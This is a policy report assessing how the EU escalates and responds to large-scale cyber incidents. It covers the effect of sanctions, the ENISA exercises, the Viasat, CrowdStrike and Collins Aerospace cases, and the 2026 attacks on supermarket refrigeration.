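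The political scientist Joseph Nye argues in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that attribution doesn't have to be perfect to deter, and that damage to a state's reputation can itself be a penalty. Punishment is only one of the four ways he gives to discourage an attack, along with good defences, economic ties that make an attack harm the attacker too, and shared norms.

The best-known case for deterrence comes from the United States, which charged five Chinese officers with hacking companies in 2014 and threatened sanctions in 2015. That September the two countries agreed not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that intrusions by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen sharply. But the decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement, and FireEye also pointed to China's military reforms. Even if the pressure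 worked, the United States had far more economic leverage and, unlike an EU member state, did not need the agreement of 26 other governments.

Evidence on other sanctions is less encouraging. Biersteker, Eckert and Tourinho's *Targeted Sanctions* (2016) judged that United Nations sanctions made targets change their behaviour in only about one case in ten. They succeeded more often, in roughly a quarter of cases, at restricting what targets could do or at sending a message. These weren't cyber sanctions. The EU's might well do worse, because UN measures bind far more countries.

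The Council's own statements are some of the clearest evidence that sanctions don't deter attackers. It sanctioned the GRU's Main Centre for Special Technologies in 2020, and in July 2026 it wrote that the centre "remains active in carrying out cyber-attacks against the Union". Intelligence officers act on orders, and many probably have no EU bank accounts to freeze. EuRepoC also found that over 69% of operations attributed to Russian actors in 2025 had disruptive elements, up from 55% a year earlier.

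EuRepoC's data show no clear sign that EU sanctions deterred cyber operations in 2025. Recorded operations against EU targets fell by 15%, from 211 in 2024 to 179 in 2025, but those against the rest of the world fell by almost 18%. If EU sanctions had caused the fall, it should have been larger in the EU. The figures cover only publicly known operations, so they can't rule out a small effect.

Researchers also lack a good way to tell what would have happened without sanctions. *EU Cyber Diplomacy Toolbox Dataset* (Sachs, Schmalfeldt and colleagues, 2024) is the first record of the measures EU institutions used up to May 2023. It helps track what the EU did, but no dataset records the attacks that people decided not to carry out. Attackers who give up also attract less attention than those who carry on, so sanctions may be more effective than they look.

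There is little reason to think that EU sanctions deter foreign intelligence services. They may work better against companies that sell hacking services or rent servers to criminals, because these companies need customers, banks and suppliers. ML.Cloud, one of those listed in July 2026, is registered in Riga, so freezing any assets it has there could seriously disrupt its business.

Even companies can adapt to sanctions, however. The United States sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian company that rented servers to criminals, in July 2025. Later sanctions targeted companies in Britain, Serbia and Uzbekistan over Aeza's operations, including alleged attempts to evade the first round, according to EuRepoC. Setting up new companies takes time and money, so the sanctions probably did some damage. To keep up, the EU would have to list new front companies within weeks, but most of its cyber listings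 so far have taken years.

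## What do the exercises show?

No government has ever declared a large-scale incident, so the EU has used its full escalation procedure only in exercises, although it has sanctioned real attackers. Exercises are therefore the main public evidence of how technicians, crisis managers and ministers would work together. They have exposed problems, especially in sharing information across borders, but they are much weaker evidence that the system would work in a real crisis.

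### Who practises what?

ENISA helps to run three series of exercises for different groups:

| Exercise | Who plays | Format | First held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Europe | Companies, national teams, crisis managers and EU bodies | A two-day simulation, normally every two years | 2010 |
| CySOPex | EU-CyCLONe officers | A yearly test of procedures and tools | 2021 |
| BlueOLEx | Senior officials of national cyber authorities | A yearly tabletop exercise, in which participants discuss an imagined crisis | 2019 |

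Cyber Europe is by far the largest exercise. Planners send the players invented events, called injects, such as a suspicious file or a journalist's question. The 2024 edition used around 28,000 of them, according to ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2024* (2024). The Luxembourg government's *Luxembourg participates in the pan-European cybersecurity exercise Cyber Europe 2026* (2026) describes the exercise as held every two years since 2010, but there was none in 2020, so the 2026 edition was only the eighth.

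CySOPex is named after standard operating procedures, the written steps that officials follow in a crisis. Portugal, which then chaired EU-CyCLONe, organised the first CySOPex with ENISA on 19 May 2021. All member states took part, according to EU Reporter's *EU member states test rapid cyber crisis management* (2021). The officers practised exchanging information and using the network's tools. The technical teams had a separate, similarly named exercise that year, CyberSOPex.

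BlueOLEx began with a pilot in Paris in 2019, after France and Spain proposed it in the NIS Cooperation Group, according to ENISA's *Blue OLEx 2021* (2021). A different member state hosts each year. Twenty-two member states attended in 2021, and ENISA's *BLUE OLEX 2023* (2023) reports that all 27 attended in 2023.

A separate exercise, EU Integrated Resolve, gives ministers' own crisis arrangements more practice and covers many kinds of crisis. The 2026 edition ran from 19 October to 20 November and included political-level debates under the IPCR, according to The Brussels Times' *EU concludes major crisis drill tackling hybrid threats, NATO coordination testing* (2026). The main wave of refrigeration attacks came on 2 November, during the exercise.

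### Cyber Europe 2026

On 10 and 11 June 2026, players faced simultaneous attacks on Europe's ports and railways. ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026) describes how the imaginary attackers got into port logistics and navigation systems, stopping cargo and nearly causing ships to collide. They also halted cross-border trains. Ransomware hit transport authorities and ticketing services, and the attackers exposed data about passengers and emergencies. Hacktivists then used the confusion to spread disinformation on social media.

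ENISA had practical reasons to choose this sector. Transport had been among the five most targeted sectors for two years, and rail and shipping combine old control equipment with modern IT. ENISA had also rated both less mature in cybersecurity than the average sector.

The players included the companies and offices that would have to deal with such an attack. In Czechia, the train operator České dráhy and the rail infrastructure manager Správa železnic took part alongside ministries and crisis bodies (Lupa.cz, 2026). Cyprus held the Council Presidency, so its Digital Security Authority led EU-CyCLONe during the exercise (Digital Security Authority, 2026). Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine also joined.

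Reported participation in Cyber Europe 2026 varies by source. ENISA gives more than 5,000 participants, the Swiss NCSC's *"Cyber Europe 2026" exercise* (2026) gives around 1,000, and Romania's cyber authority gives over 950, according to AGERPRES's *Over 950 cybersecurity experts participate in Cyber Europe 2026 international exercise* (2026). ENISA's own figures for the 2024 exercise show a similar gap. Its *Cyber Europe tests the EU Cyber Preparedness in the Energy Sector* (2024) gave over 1,000 experts, while its later report estimated 5,000 participants.

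The most likely explanation is that the smaller figures count registered people and the larger ones include their colleagues. *Cyber Europe 2022* (Christoforatos, Lella and colleagues, 2022) reports 918 registered participants but notes that some organisations registered one shared mailbox for several teams. The figure of 5,000 is therefore best read as an estimate.

### Testing the Blueprint and the Reserve

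The European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026) describes the exercise as the first EU-wide test of the 2025 Blueprint. The exercise ended nine days before EU-CyCLONe's diagrams of who informs whom were due and a year before the deadline for the common severity scale. Unless the network finished early, participants tested the plan without two of the tools meant to make it work.

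Players also had to request help from the Cybersecurity Reserve through ENISA's standard procedure. ENISA hasn't said whether they all managed it or whether it answered within 48 hours. The exercise could show whether officials understood the procedure, but not whether private providers would have enough experts free if ten countries asked for help in the same week.

ENISA promised to evaluate the exercise and write after-action reports setting out the weaknesses, but it doesn't appear to have published any by late November 2026. That isn't unusually slow, since the reports on the 2022 and 2024 editions both came out in December. Until a report is published, outsiders know what the players were supposed to practise but not how well they did it.

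### What did the earlier editions find?

The public findings from the 2022 exercise are limited. The scenario began with disinformation about manipulated laboratory results and an attack on hospital networks, and one of its ten objectives was to test the link between the technical and operational levels. Soon after the exercise, ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2022* (2022) said that the role of the CSIRTs Network and EU-CyCLONe's draft procedures still needed to be examined, and promised a deeper analysis.

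The published report contains little of that analysis. ENISA shared the detailed findings only with the planners, and presented the participants' lessons as a word cloud with terms such as "communication", "procedures" and "clear". Christoforatos and colleagues called the exercise a success because everyone involved had found something to improve. That is a reasonable standard for training but a poor test of whether Europe is ready, because a badly prepared country would also find things to improve.

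ENISA's after-action report (2024) on the 2024 exercise, which dealt with attacks on the energy sector, is far more useful. Energy companies reported incidents well to their national authorities and CSIRTs, but observers found no evidence that the companies exchanged information with their counterparts in other countries.

An incident at a gas storage site involving two member states exposed a more serious problem. Observers saw no clear evidence that authorities receiving incident reports asked about effects abroad. Some CSIRTs named other affected countries, but it was unclear how they had identified them. The gas sector also had no procedure for activating measures in a cross-border incident. Electricity was better prepared, because an EU code for the sector describes how to assess cross-border effects and involves the authorities that sit in EU-CyCLONe.

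Cyber authorities also struggled to judge how an attack affected energy supplies. That information has to come from energy companies and regulators, and EU-CyCLONe can't advise ministers without it.

One aim of the 2024 exercise was to check how quickly and adequately the CSIRTs Network and EU-CyCLONe communicated. ENISA concluded that the exercise had met its key objectives overall, but didn't publish a specific finding on this communication. Outsiders therefore can't compare the result with the auditors' later criticism of how the two networks work together.

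### What do the senior officials' exercises add?

BlueOLEx deals more directly with escalation decisions, but the public learns even less about its results. The 2021 and 2022 editions tested EU-CyCLONe's procedures at senior level, and in 2023 the network practised working with the political level.

In 2024, officials met in Rome and worked from that year's Cyber Europe scenario. According to ENISA's *BlueOLEx 2024 exercise* (2024), they discussed how to share information effectively and what criteria to use for escalation. Technical experts observed, and the lessons informed the revision of the Blueprint. EU-CyCLONe's Hungarian chair said the exercise demonstrated the network's critical role, but the chair was not a neutral judge. A discussion among senior officials also can't show how quickly their offices would react at night.

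According to ENISA's annual report, its Management Board praised the agency for running BlueOLEx in 2025, but the praise included no findings about how the officials performed.

### Which weaknesses recur?

Poor information sharing across borders is the best-supported weakness, because it appeared in a real incident as well as an exercise. In the 2024 exercise, authorities didn't visibly check whether an incident affected neighbouring countries. In the airport attack of September 2025, the affected states didn't notify each other. NIS2 had replaced the older reporting rules between the two events, so new rules alone evidently hadn't fixed the problem.

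The next problem is unclear roles and procedures. Participants in 2022 seem to have asked for clearer guidelines and better procedures, though the evidence is only a word cloud. In 2024, unclear roles were one of the two main difficulties, and the criteria for escalation were still under discussion at BlueOLEx in November. The Council has since rewritten the Blueprint but did not settle who declares a large-scale incident or a cyber crisis.

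The other main difficulty in 2024 was poor preparation, especially among first-time players. Only 30% of them felt prepared or extremely prepared, compared with 60% of those who had played before. Experience probably helps, but organisations that return may also have been better prepared from the start. Some information about the technical tools reached players late. Planners, too, had asked for more training in 2022.

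These comparisons can't show whether Europe is improving. Each edition covered a different sector and had mostly different participants, so better results in 2026 could mean that railways are better prepared than gas companies. ENISA could get a cleaner comparison by replaying part of an old scenario after the participants had made changes. After the 2024 exercise, it offered to do this if there was enough demand.

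### What can an exercise prove?

Exercises give better evidence of failure than of success. Players know that something is about to happen and have people ready to deal with it. If they still don't warn a neighbouring country, they may well do worse when an incident is unexpected and fewer people are on duty. A missing procedure, such as one for cross-border gas incidents, is even stronger evidence because its absence doesn't depend on how seriously the players took the exercise.

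Even a failure in an exercise may not reflect a real weakness. A player may skip a phone call because the person they would call isn't taking part, or because the planners have sent too many scripted events at once. The 2024 findings also relied on observers' impressions, and an observer can miss a private message between two countries.

Success is harder to interpret for three reasons. First, Cyber Europe's planners write the scenario to grow from a large-scale incident into a crisis, so participants soon know it will be serious. A duty officer facing a real attack may see only a failed ticket machine and have to decide whether to wake anyone up.

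Second, the participants have time to prepare. ENISA's *Cyber Europe* disclosed in advance that several rail and maritime incidents would happen at once across the EU in the exercise. The companies that take part may also care more about security than those that don't.

Third, a government faces no consequences for calling an imaginary attack large-scale. No minister has to explain it to voters, no company loses customers and no intelligence service puts an informant at risk. If officials in an exercise agree within an hour that an incident is large-scale, they show that they understand the definition, but in a real attack their governments might still hesitate for days.

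The players' own opinions don't solve this problem, because players can feel more ready without responding any faster. In 2024, at least 64% of players answered, and 92% of those said the exercise had significantly improved their readiness. That is about 59% of all players, even if everyone who didn't answer disagreed. But ENISA itself found that new players in particular were less prepared than they had thought.

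Exercises still have benefits that a survey can't measure well. Officials learn who their counterparts are and whether the secure tools work, and they can find out that a phone number is out of date before they need it in an emergency.

Planners could also make the escalation decision harder. They could give Sweden evidence of a fault in port software and Poland evidence of delayed ships, without telling either country that the two were connected. In some versions of the scenario the fault would be minor, so escalating every time would be a mistake. Poland might also receive information it had good reason to keep secret. The planners could then record when each country contacted the other, when the CSIRTs Network alerted EU-CyCLONe, and what information was missing at each step.

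After the 2024 exercise, ENISA proposed a more modest improvement, a dashboard to track which injects had reached the players and whether they had dealt with them. It hoped to have the dashboard ready before summer 2026, if there was enough money. If it was ready in time, the 2026 report could be the first to measure how players responded as well as how prepared they felt.

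## What did the networks do about Viasat, CrowdStrike and Collins Aerospace?

Unlike players in an exercise, officials had no warning in February 2022, when hackers cut off Viasat satellite internet users across Europe. They also had none in July 2024, when a faulty CrowdStrike security update crashed computers around the world, or in September 2025, when ransomware disabled Collins Aerospace check-in systems at several airports. Each time, a problem at one supplier spread to several member states within hours.

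The public record shows far more about what companies and national agencies did than about what passed through the CSIRTs Network and EU-CyCLONe:

| | Viasat, 2022 | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Collins Aerospace, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | Satellite modems, after an attack | Windows computers, after a faulty update | Check-in and boarding software, after a ransomware attack |
| Member states hit | Several, including Germany and France | Many, including Germany, the Netherlands and Spain | Belgium, Germany and Ireland |
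| CSIRTs Network | Exchanges not public | Exchanges not public | Didn't inform EU-CyCLONe; other exchanges not public |
| EU-CyCLONe | No basis in EU law yet; activity not public | Activity not public | Not informed by the CSIRTs Network |
| Political level | IPCR already active for the war; EU blamed Russia after 75 days | No known IPCR activation | No known IPCR activation |
| Significant impact on two member states? | Arguable | Very probably | Probably |

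### Viasat: satellite modems fail as the war begins

Viasat, a US company, provides internet access in Europe through a satellite called KA-SAT. In the early hours of 24 February 2022, hackers broke into the satellite's ground network. According to Viasat, they got in through a misconfigured remote access device, reached the system for managing customers' modems and sent commands to tens of thousands of modems at once. The commands overwrote part of each modem's memory, so the modems could no longer connect.

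The Viasat attack did its damage on the ground, although the European Policy Centre's *Lessons from the Ukrainian cyber front* describes the satellites as knocked out. *UA Crisis*, a presentation by ENISA's head of sector operations and situational awareness (de Crescenzo, 2022), put the number of disabled terminals at several tens of thousands, across many industries.

The attack was aimed at Ukraine, but customers elsewhere used the same network. The German manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines with a combined capacity of some 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept producing electricity in automatic mode, and grid operators had other means of communication, so the power supply was not disrupted. But engineers could no longer check or reset turbines remotely, and some faults would have required a site visit. In France, nearly 9,000 customers of the internet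 provider Nordnet lost their connection.

Authorities in different countries therefore saw different problems. Enercon told the German cybersecurity agency, the BSI, about turbines it couldn't reach, while in France the most visible effect was that households lost internet access. The CSIRTs Network existed partly to recognise when problems like these come from the same attack.

The information its members exchanged that day isn't public. By the end of June, ENISA could compare how the war's cyberattacks had affected the EU. De Crescenzo reported that Viasat had caused the biggest spill-over, while malware designed to wipe Ukrainian computers had hardly spread. ENISA clearly had information about several countries by then, which could have come from the CSIRTs Network on the first morning, or from company statements and news reports over the following four months.

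EU-CyCLONe's part is just as unclear, though its crisis managers had practised four weeks before the attack. *French presidency of the EU* (2022), by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes an exercise on 26 and 27 January in which the agency brought together all 27 member states, ENISA and the Commission. It was part of a series meant to test the link between national authorities and the political bodies in Brussels.

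EU-CyCLONe had no legal duties before NIS2, so if its members exchanged situation reports about the Viasat modems, they did so voluntarily.

### The EU blames Russia

The IPCR was soon running for the war as a whole, but ministers also had refugees, sanctions and energy supplies to deal with. The EU's main public response to the Viasat attack came on 10 May 2022, when the High Representative blamed Russia on behalf of all member states. Britain also blamed Russia that day, according to BusinessLIVE's *Russia behind crippling cyberattack ahead of invasion of Ukraine, says EU* (2022).

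The European Union's declaration, *Russian cyber operations against Ukraine*, says the attack took place one hour before the invasion and made the military aggression easier. A later declaration, quoted by Security Affairs, referred back to the attribution and warned that cyberattacks connected with the war created "unacceptable risks of spillover effects".

The EU's attribution took 75 days, which is quick by its standards, since the NotPetya sanctions took more than three years. The war probably helped, because governments had far less reason than usual to protect relations with Moscow. But the attribution played no part in the recovery. Affected customers, including households in France, needed working modems more than an attribution, and Viasat had already shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March.

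The EU said in the declaration that the attack had "a significant impact", causing outages in Ukraine and affecting several member states. This wording nearly matches the two-country test for classifying an incident as large-scale, but it puts the heaviest effects in Ukraine.

The facts support either classification. Tens of thousands of terminals stopped working across several countries, but the German turbines kept turning and most people in the EU noticed nothing. The definition wasn't yet binding in 2022, so governments could legally ignore it.

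### CrowdStrike: a failure without an attacker

CrowdStrike, another US company, makes security software called Falcon. Falcon runs deep inside Windows to stop malware early, so a serious error in it can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends out small files that describe new methods of attack. On Friday 19 July 2024, at 06:09 in Brussels, it released one that made Falcon check 21 pieces of information when the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing one from memory it wasn't supposed to access, and Windows crashed.

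CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 07:27, after 78 minutes. That protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but many that had already crashed kept crashing on every restart before they could download the correction. Someone had to start each of these in a special mode and delete one file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, which some organisations had stored on servers that had crashed too. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million computers.

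The effects in the EU were serious. Berlin's airport stopped flights for several hours, and the Dutch airline KLM suspended most of its operations. Spanish airports checked in passengers by hand. The university hospital in Schleswig-Holstein, in northern Germany, cancelled non-urgent operations at both its sites.

Crashed screens everywhere made the incident obvious, but the authorities urgently needed to know whether it was an attack. The French agency ANSSI said it had no evidence of one, and CrowdStrike's chief executive publicly ruled one out late that morning, Brussels time. National agencies, including the BSI, passed on CrowdStrike's repair instructions and warned about fraudsters offering fake repair tools.

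The two networks don't appear to have published an account of what they did during the CrowdStrike outage. ENISA had run Cyber Europe 2024 a month earlier, so many of the officials had recently practised working together. But Hungary had taken over the Council Presidency, and with it the chair of EU-CyCLONe, less than three weeks before the outage.

Only CrowdStrike could correct the file, and only people with access to the computers could repair them, so the networks could at most spread reliable instructions and tell each other which services were down. Much of the delay came from repairing computers by hand. If each repair took 15 minutes, a hospital with 3,000 crashed computers would need 750 hours of work, or 30 hours without a break for a team of 25 technicians.

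CrowdStrike is still the easiest of the incidents to call large-scale. Under NIS2, an incident can qualify even if nobody intended any harm. Flights stopped in Germany and the Netherlands, and a German hospital postponed operations, so both countries seem to have suffered a significant impact.

Yet no state reported the CrowdStrike outage as large-scale, according to CNA's account of the audit. The press accounts leave unclear whether the outage was one of the two significant cross-border incidents reported for 2024. Governments have a partial excuse, because they still had three months to transpose NIS2, and CrowdStrike had identified the cause and published a fix before most officials could have gathered evidence from a second country.

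### Collins Aerospace: paper boarding passes

Collins Aerospace, a subsidiary of the US defence company RTX, supplies airports with MUSE, a system that lets airlines share check-in desks and boarding gates. On the evening of Friday 19 September 2025, ransomware disabled MUSE at several airports.

On Saturday, Brussels Airport said that the supplier had suffered a cyberattack. London Heathrow and Berlin called the disruption a technical problem, according to Diario y Radio Universidad Chile's *Caos en aeropuertos europeos* (2025). Berlin's airport also stressed that it was not the target and had suffered only indirectly. That was true, but it could have misled an official deciding whether to report the incident. Under NIS2, that decision depends on how badly the disruption affected the organisation's services, even if the attacker targeted someone else.

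The damage varied widely as well:

| Airport | What happened |
|---|---|
| Brussels | Manual check-in, with 14 flights cancelled by Saturday afternoon and 60 of about 550 on Monday |
| Berlin | Passenger lists on paper, and delays of over an hour on Monday, just after the city's marathon |
| Dublin | Some manual procedures, with little disruption |
| Münster/Osnabrück | Switched to its own system within about 30 minutes, with no effect on passengers |
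| London Heathrow (outside the EU) | Manual check-in and long delays for some passengers |

Reporter.gr's *Κυβερνοεπίθεση πίσω από το blackout στα αεροδρόμια της Ευρώπης* gives the Monday figures for Brussels and Berlin, citing Reuters. By then, Brussels had resorted to checking passengers in on iPads and laptops.

The European institutions knew about the attack almost immediately. On Saturday the Commission said it was monitoring the situation and saw no sign that the attack was widespread or severe. On Monday ENISA publicly confirmed that it was ransomware. Travel Extra's *Collins Aerospace attack was ransomware* reports that ENISA had identified the type of malware but wouldn't name it, and that the agency said law enforcement was investigating.

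ENISA therefore had fairly detailed knowledge within three days, even though the auditors found that no affected state had notified it. The most likely explanation is informal contact with national teams, the police or the company, but ENISA hasn't said where it got the information. The auditors' finding covers only formal notification, so national officials may also have phoned each other throughout the weekend.

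According to press accounts of the audit, no state treated the attack as a significant cross-border incident, and the CSIRTs Network didn't inform EU-CyCLONe. EU-CyCLONe could have acted anyway, since each network decides for itself when to activate and the attack was front-page news. So the failure to inform it can't fully explain why it had no formal part in the response.

One reason notifications are missing from Germany and Ireland may be that both were late in writing NIS2 into national law. Germany did so only that December, and Ireland still hadn't by July 2026. Lateness doesn't explain the missing notifications from Belgium, whose main airport suffered the most, because Belgium wrote the directive into law on time.

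Whether the attack was large-scale depends mainly on whether Germany counts as the second affected member state that the definition requires. Belgium is the first, because Brussels had to cancel about 11% of its flights on the Monday, a significant disruption at the country's main airport. The disruption in Dublin was too small to count, and London is excluded because Britain isn't a member state. Germany probably does count, because Berlin had no working check-in system for at least three days. But NIS2 doesn't settle the point, and a German official could reply that passengers still flew and that an hour's delay at one airport isn't a significant impact on a country of over 80 million people.

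Ten months later, the European Commission's *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EC) N° 300/2008* (2026), which covers aviation security, described long queues, delays and cancellations. It said the incident showed how aviation systems can suffer "large-scale outages with rapid knock-on effects". This description is not a legal classification, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's assessment on the first day.

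### Where was informal contact enough?

Informal contact works well when the facts are already public and everyone needs the same advice. The CrowdStrike outage is the best example. The company published the cause and the fix, no intelligence service had a source to protect, and national agencies could copy the instructions without asking permission. Spanish authorities would have learned little from a formal German notification.

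It also seems to have been enough for ENISA to tell the public what kind of attack had hit the airports. But an informal message reaches only the people the sender knows. If an official in Brussels phones a friend in Berlin, officials in Dublin don't find out, and neither do those in countries where airports use the same software and it still works. Nobody has to pass the message on to crisis managers, and there may be no record of it for a later review.

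The formal steps failed most clearly in the Collins Aerospace case. Article 23 of NIS2 leaves authorities some room for judgment, but an attack on airports in three member states seems to have warranted a notification.

Germany didn't call in EU experts either, according to dpa-AFX, but this matters less. ENISA had taken on the Cybersecurity Reserve only a few weeks before, and outside specialists couldn't have done much at Berlin's airport while Collins was rebuilding the system, though they might have helped check whether any of the airport's own computers were infected.

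Outsiders can't tell whether the formal steps worked better for Viasat and CrowdStrike than for Collins Aerospace. The failure in the airport attack is documented, and press accounts single it out. No auditor has publicly criticised how the steps worked in the other two cases, but the networks' own records of those cases aren't public.

Secrecy is also a poor explanation for the airport failure. Governments had stronger reasons to be secretive about Viasat, which involved a hostile state at war. A police investigation could justify withholding some technical details about Collins, but not the fact that an airport had lost its check-in system, which passengers could already see.

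### What could faster escalation have changed?

Faster escalation could not have prevented any of the initial damage. The Viasat modems failed within a few hours, in the middle of the night. CrowdStrike's faulty file was available for 78 minutes, and a national team that had understood the problem after half an hour could hardly have warned all of Europe in the remaining 48. In the Collins Aerospace attack, the ransomware had already disabled the check-in desks when the airports noticed it.

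But recovery took days or weeks in each case, so there was time for escalation to help. After the Viasat attack, it could have helped governments find out who else depended on the modems. The attack unexpectedly affected Enercon's wind turbines, and it may also have affected others, such as water pumps or emergency services in remote areas. EU-CyCLONe could have collected a list of these users from each country and asked Viasat to send replacement modems to the most important ones first. Whether anyone did this isn't public.

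The benefit would have been smaller in the CrowdStrike outage. Ministers could have asked for spare technicians to go to hospitals before offices, but each government could have arranged that itself. Sending technicians abroad would have made little sense when nearly every country needed its own.

The airports probably had the most to gain. According to Travel Extra, Collins was close to restoring its system by Monday, but Brussels Airport wasn't sure the system was secure. The airport had good reason to be careful, because a leaked memo to Heathrow staff said Collins had already rebuilt its systems once and then found the hackers still inside.

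Belgium, Germany and Ireland all had to decide whether it was safe to reconnect, and the most important information may have been in London. If the CSIRTs Network had asked Collins and the British authorities on behalf of all three, the airports could have relied on one technical assessment. Reopening the Brussels desks even a day earlier as a result could have prevented dozens of cancellations. If the assessment had been negative, Brussels would have known to rent more laptops.

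A minister could have done little to speed this up, and activating the IPCR for a queue at Brussels Airport would have been excessive. It was more useful for technicians in one country to contact technicians in another, and then to tell crisis managers so that they could plan for several days of manual check-in.

Escalation would also be more useful if governments knew in advance which organisations relied on the same supplier. NIS2 allows EU-wide risk assessments of important supply chains, and the European Commission describes one for the detection equipment used at airports, ports and borders. The assessment found heavy reliance on suppliers from outside the EU and serious weaknesses in remote maintenance, and ranked dependence on one or a few manufacturers among the top risks. It did not cover check-in software, but a similar assessment of systems like MUSE could give a duty officer a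 list of airports to call on the first night of an incident.

In 2025, the Commission also prepared an amendment to create a more efficient way of sharing information about aviation security incidents. This could give airports a second route for warnings, but someone at the first airport would still have to decide to send one.

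## How did the EU respond to the 2026 attacks on supermarket refrigeration?

In October 2026 France warned others faster than the countries hit by the airport attack had a year earlier. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published an alert the day hackers sabotaged refrigeration in hundreds of shops. Three weeks later, attackers did much the same in other member states. EU-CyCLONe met the day after this second wave, and a week after it France accused Iran of the first wave.

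### The October attack

Early on Monday 12 October, hackers took control of refrigeration equipment in French shops over the internet and forced it to defrost. Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, according to Gulf News' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges*, and the Intermarché chain reported losing tens of millions of euros in one day. At least 15 fires broke out.

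Early counts of affected shops covered only a few chains and grew as more reports came in. The news agency AFP first counted 150 to 200 Intermarché shops and nearly 100 belonging to Coopérative U, according to *Une cyberattaque contre les systèmes frigorifiques paralyse des centaines de supermarchés français* (Techniques de l'Ingénieur, 2026). *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) cited a French broadcaster's figure of about 300 for Intermarché and its sister chain Netto.

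The usual figure of 700 comes from a report that French intelligence and cyber agencies published on 9 November. According to The New Arab's *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges*, it counts the commercial sites that the hackers targeted. Most were supermarkets, but the total includes butchers, food factories and a slaughterhouse, so Gulf News' figure of 700 supermarkets is slightly too high. The number of sites that lost food may be lower still.

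### What did France share?

On 12 October, ANSSI's response team, CERT-FR, issued an alert naming two series of controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss. The next day it added Copeland and Dixell equipment, according to Imaz Press' *Cyberattaque contre la chaîne du froid* (2026). CERT-FR told operators to take the controllers off the public internet, check the defrost settings, change default passwords and restore remote access only through a protected connection.

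Other countries picked up the French alert quickly. Romania's cyber agency passed it on within about two days, according to Gândul's *Incident de securitate ce vizează vulnerabilități ale unor instalații frigorifice*. The agency noted that the alert didn't include the affected software versions or any indicators of compromise. Romanian shops therefore knew what to secure but had no attacker addresses to search for in their logs.

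France may have shared more in private. ANSSI said it was regularly exchanging information with its European counterparts, according to Global Security Mag's *incident de sécurité ciblant les contrôleurs à distance des installations de réfrigération* (2026). The CSIRTs Network is the obvious channel for that, but neither ANSSI nor the network has published what the teams sent each other. The New Arab reported that Microsoft had privately linked the attack to Iran by about 26 October, a week before the second wave. If French investigators suspected the same, they had a reason to withhold the attackers' addresses for a while.

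Shops could have disconnected their freezers from the internet without knowing who the attackers were, so secrecy can't explain why so much equipment stayed exposed.

### Why did the equipment stay online?

Manufacturers and researchers had warned about these controllers well before October. The security company Claroty had found flaws in a Danfoss model, and Danfoss released an update in August 2025, according to Cooling Post. Claroty had counted more than 2,700 of the devices exposed to the internet. On 14 October, Claroty confirmed that some Danfoss controllers were still exposed online, according to Tom's Guide's *Cyberattaque des frigos de supermarchés*. By then, CERT-FR was warning that attacks were probably continuing. An E.Leclerc supermarket in southern France had lost its stock on the night of 12 October in an attack through its Dixell equipment, which wasn't in the first version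 of the alert.

After the October attack, the security company Kaspersky pointed to two search engines for connected devices, which listed about 4,300 and 4,500 units, according to Algérie360's *Cyberattaque contre des supermarchés*. These figures may cover different products from Claroty's count, so they don't show that exposure had grown. Neither count shows how many devices were in the EU.

ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, told the French Senate that he blamed direct exposure to the internet and weak passwords, and that the hackers hadn't used the documented Danfoss flaws, according to Tom's Guide's *Après la cyberattaque des supermarchés, les experts craignent le pire*. Installing updates would therefore not have been enough. ITPro's *France blames Iran for fridge attacks* attributes the attack to a "known flaw", but Strubel's account is more reliable because his agency investigated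 the attack.

Disconnecting a controller is difficult because maintenance companies use remote access to adjust equipment without visiting each shop. MeNow's *Frigos piratés dans les supermarchés* (2026) points out that a shop manager may not know who has access. The owner of Intermarché said Danfoss managed the affected systems, so the chain may not have seen the settings as its own responsibility. The French recommendations also advised shops to check their insurance policies before cutting off the data they sent to their refrigeration contractor. Disconnecting immediately might have put their cover at risk.

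Resetting a shop's controller removes the hackers' changes, but the hackers can get back in if the owner reconnects it in the same way. 24 Chasa reports a Chatham House researcher's view that Europe has enough information and rules but lacks implementation, especially in small organisations.

The clearest support for that view comes from France. Strubel told senators that work to protect refrigerators in the health sector had been "very effective". HeadTopics' *France Blames Iran's Revolutionary Guards for Cyber-Attacks on Supermarket Fridges Across Europe* reports that the November attackers still changed temperatures at three French blood bank sites. Staff moved the blood to other units and lost none of it.

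### How many countries did the second wave hit?

The second wave came on 1 and 2 November and hit more than 100 establishments, far fewer than in October but across many more countries. Press counts range from six to nine countries. The Korea Times' *Caught cold* and Xinhua list the same seven. HeadTopics' *Cyberattaque européenne* also says seven but names eight, including Germany. The Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat lists nine, adding Italy and Portugal to the Korea Times' seven. None of these lists includes Poland or France.

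| Member state | Evidence of an attack in the second wave |
|---|---|
| Belgium, Estonia, Ireland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden | Named in all the full lists |
| Finland | Named in most lists, but the retailer Kesko had not established the cause |
| Italy, Portugal | Named only in the longest list |
| Germany | Named in one list and in a later German news report, without details |
| Poland | The national team confirmed that attackers had targeted two devices |
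| France | Three blood bank sites |

There is some evidence that 12 countries were affected, but damage to shops is well documented in only about half of them. The lower figures date from the first day or two, when some chains were still checking their equipment.

### What did the EU bodies do?

The Commission held two meetings on 3 November, one of them through EU-CyCLONe, to establish what had happened and agree on a joint response, according to RMF24's *Cyberataki na żywność w Europie. KE zwołuje pilne narady*. The Commission didn't publish the results. A spokesperson said the incidents weren't isolated but left it to national investigators to identify those responsible, according to Fakti.bg's *EC warns*.

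Governments also acted on their own. Italy held an emergency meeting that day with the heads of its intelligence services and its cyber agency, and the agency issued technical guidance for retailers.

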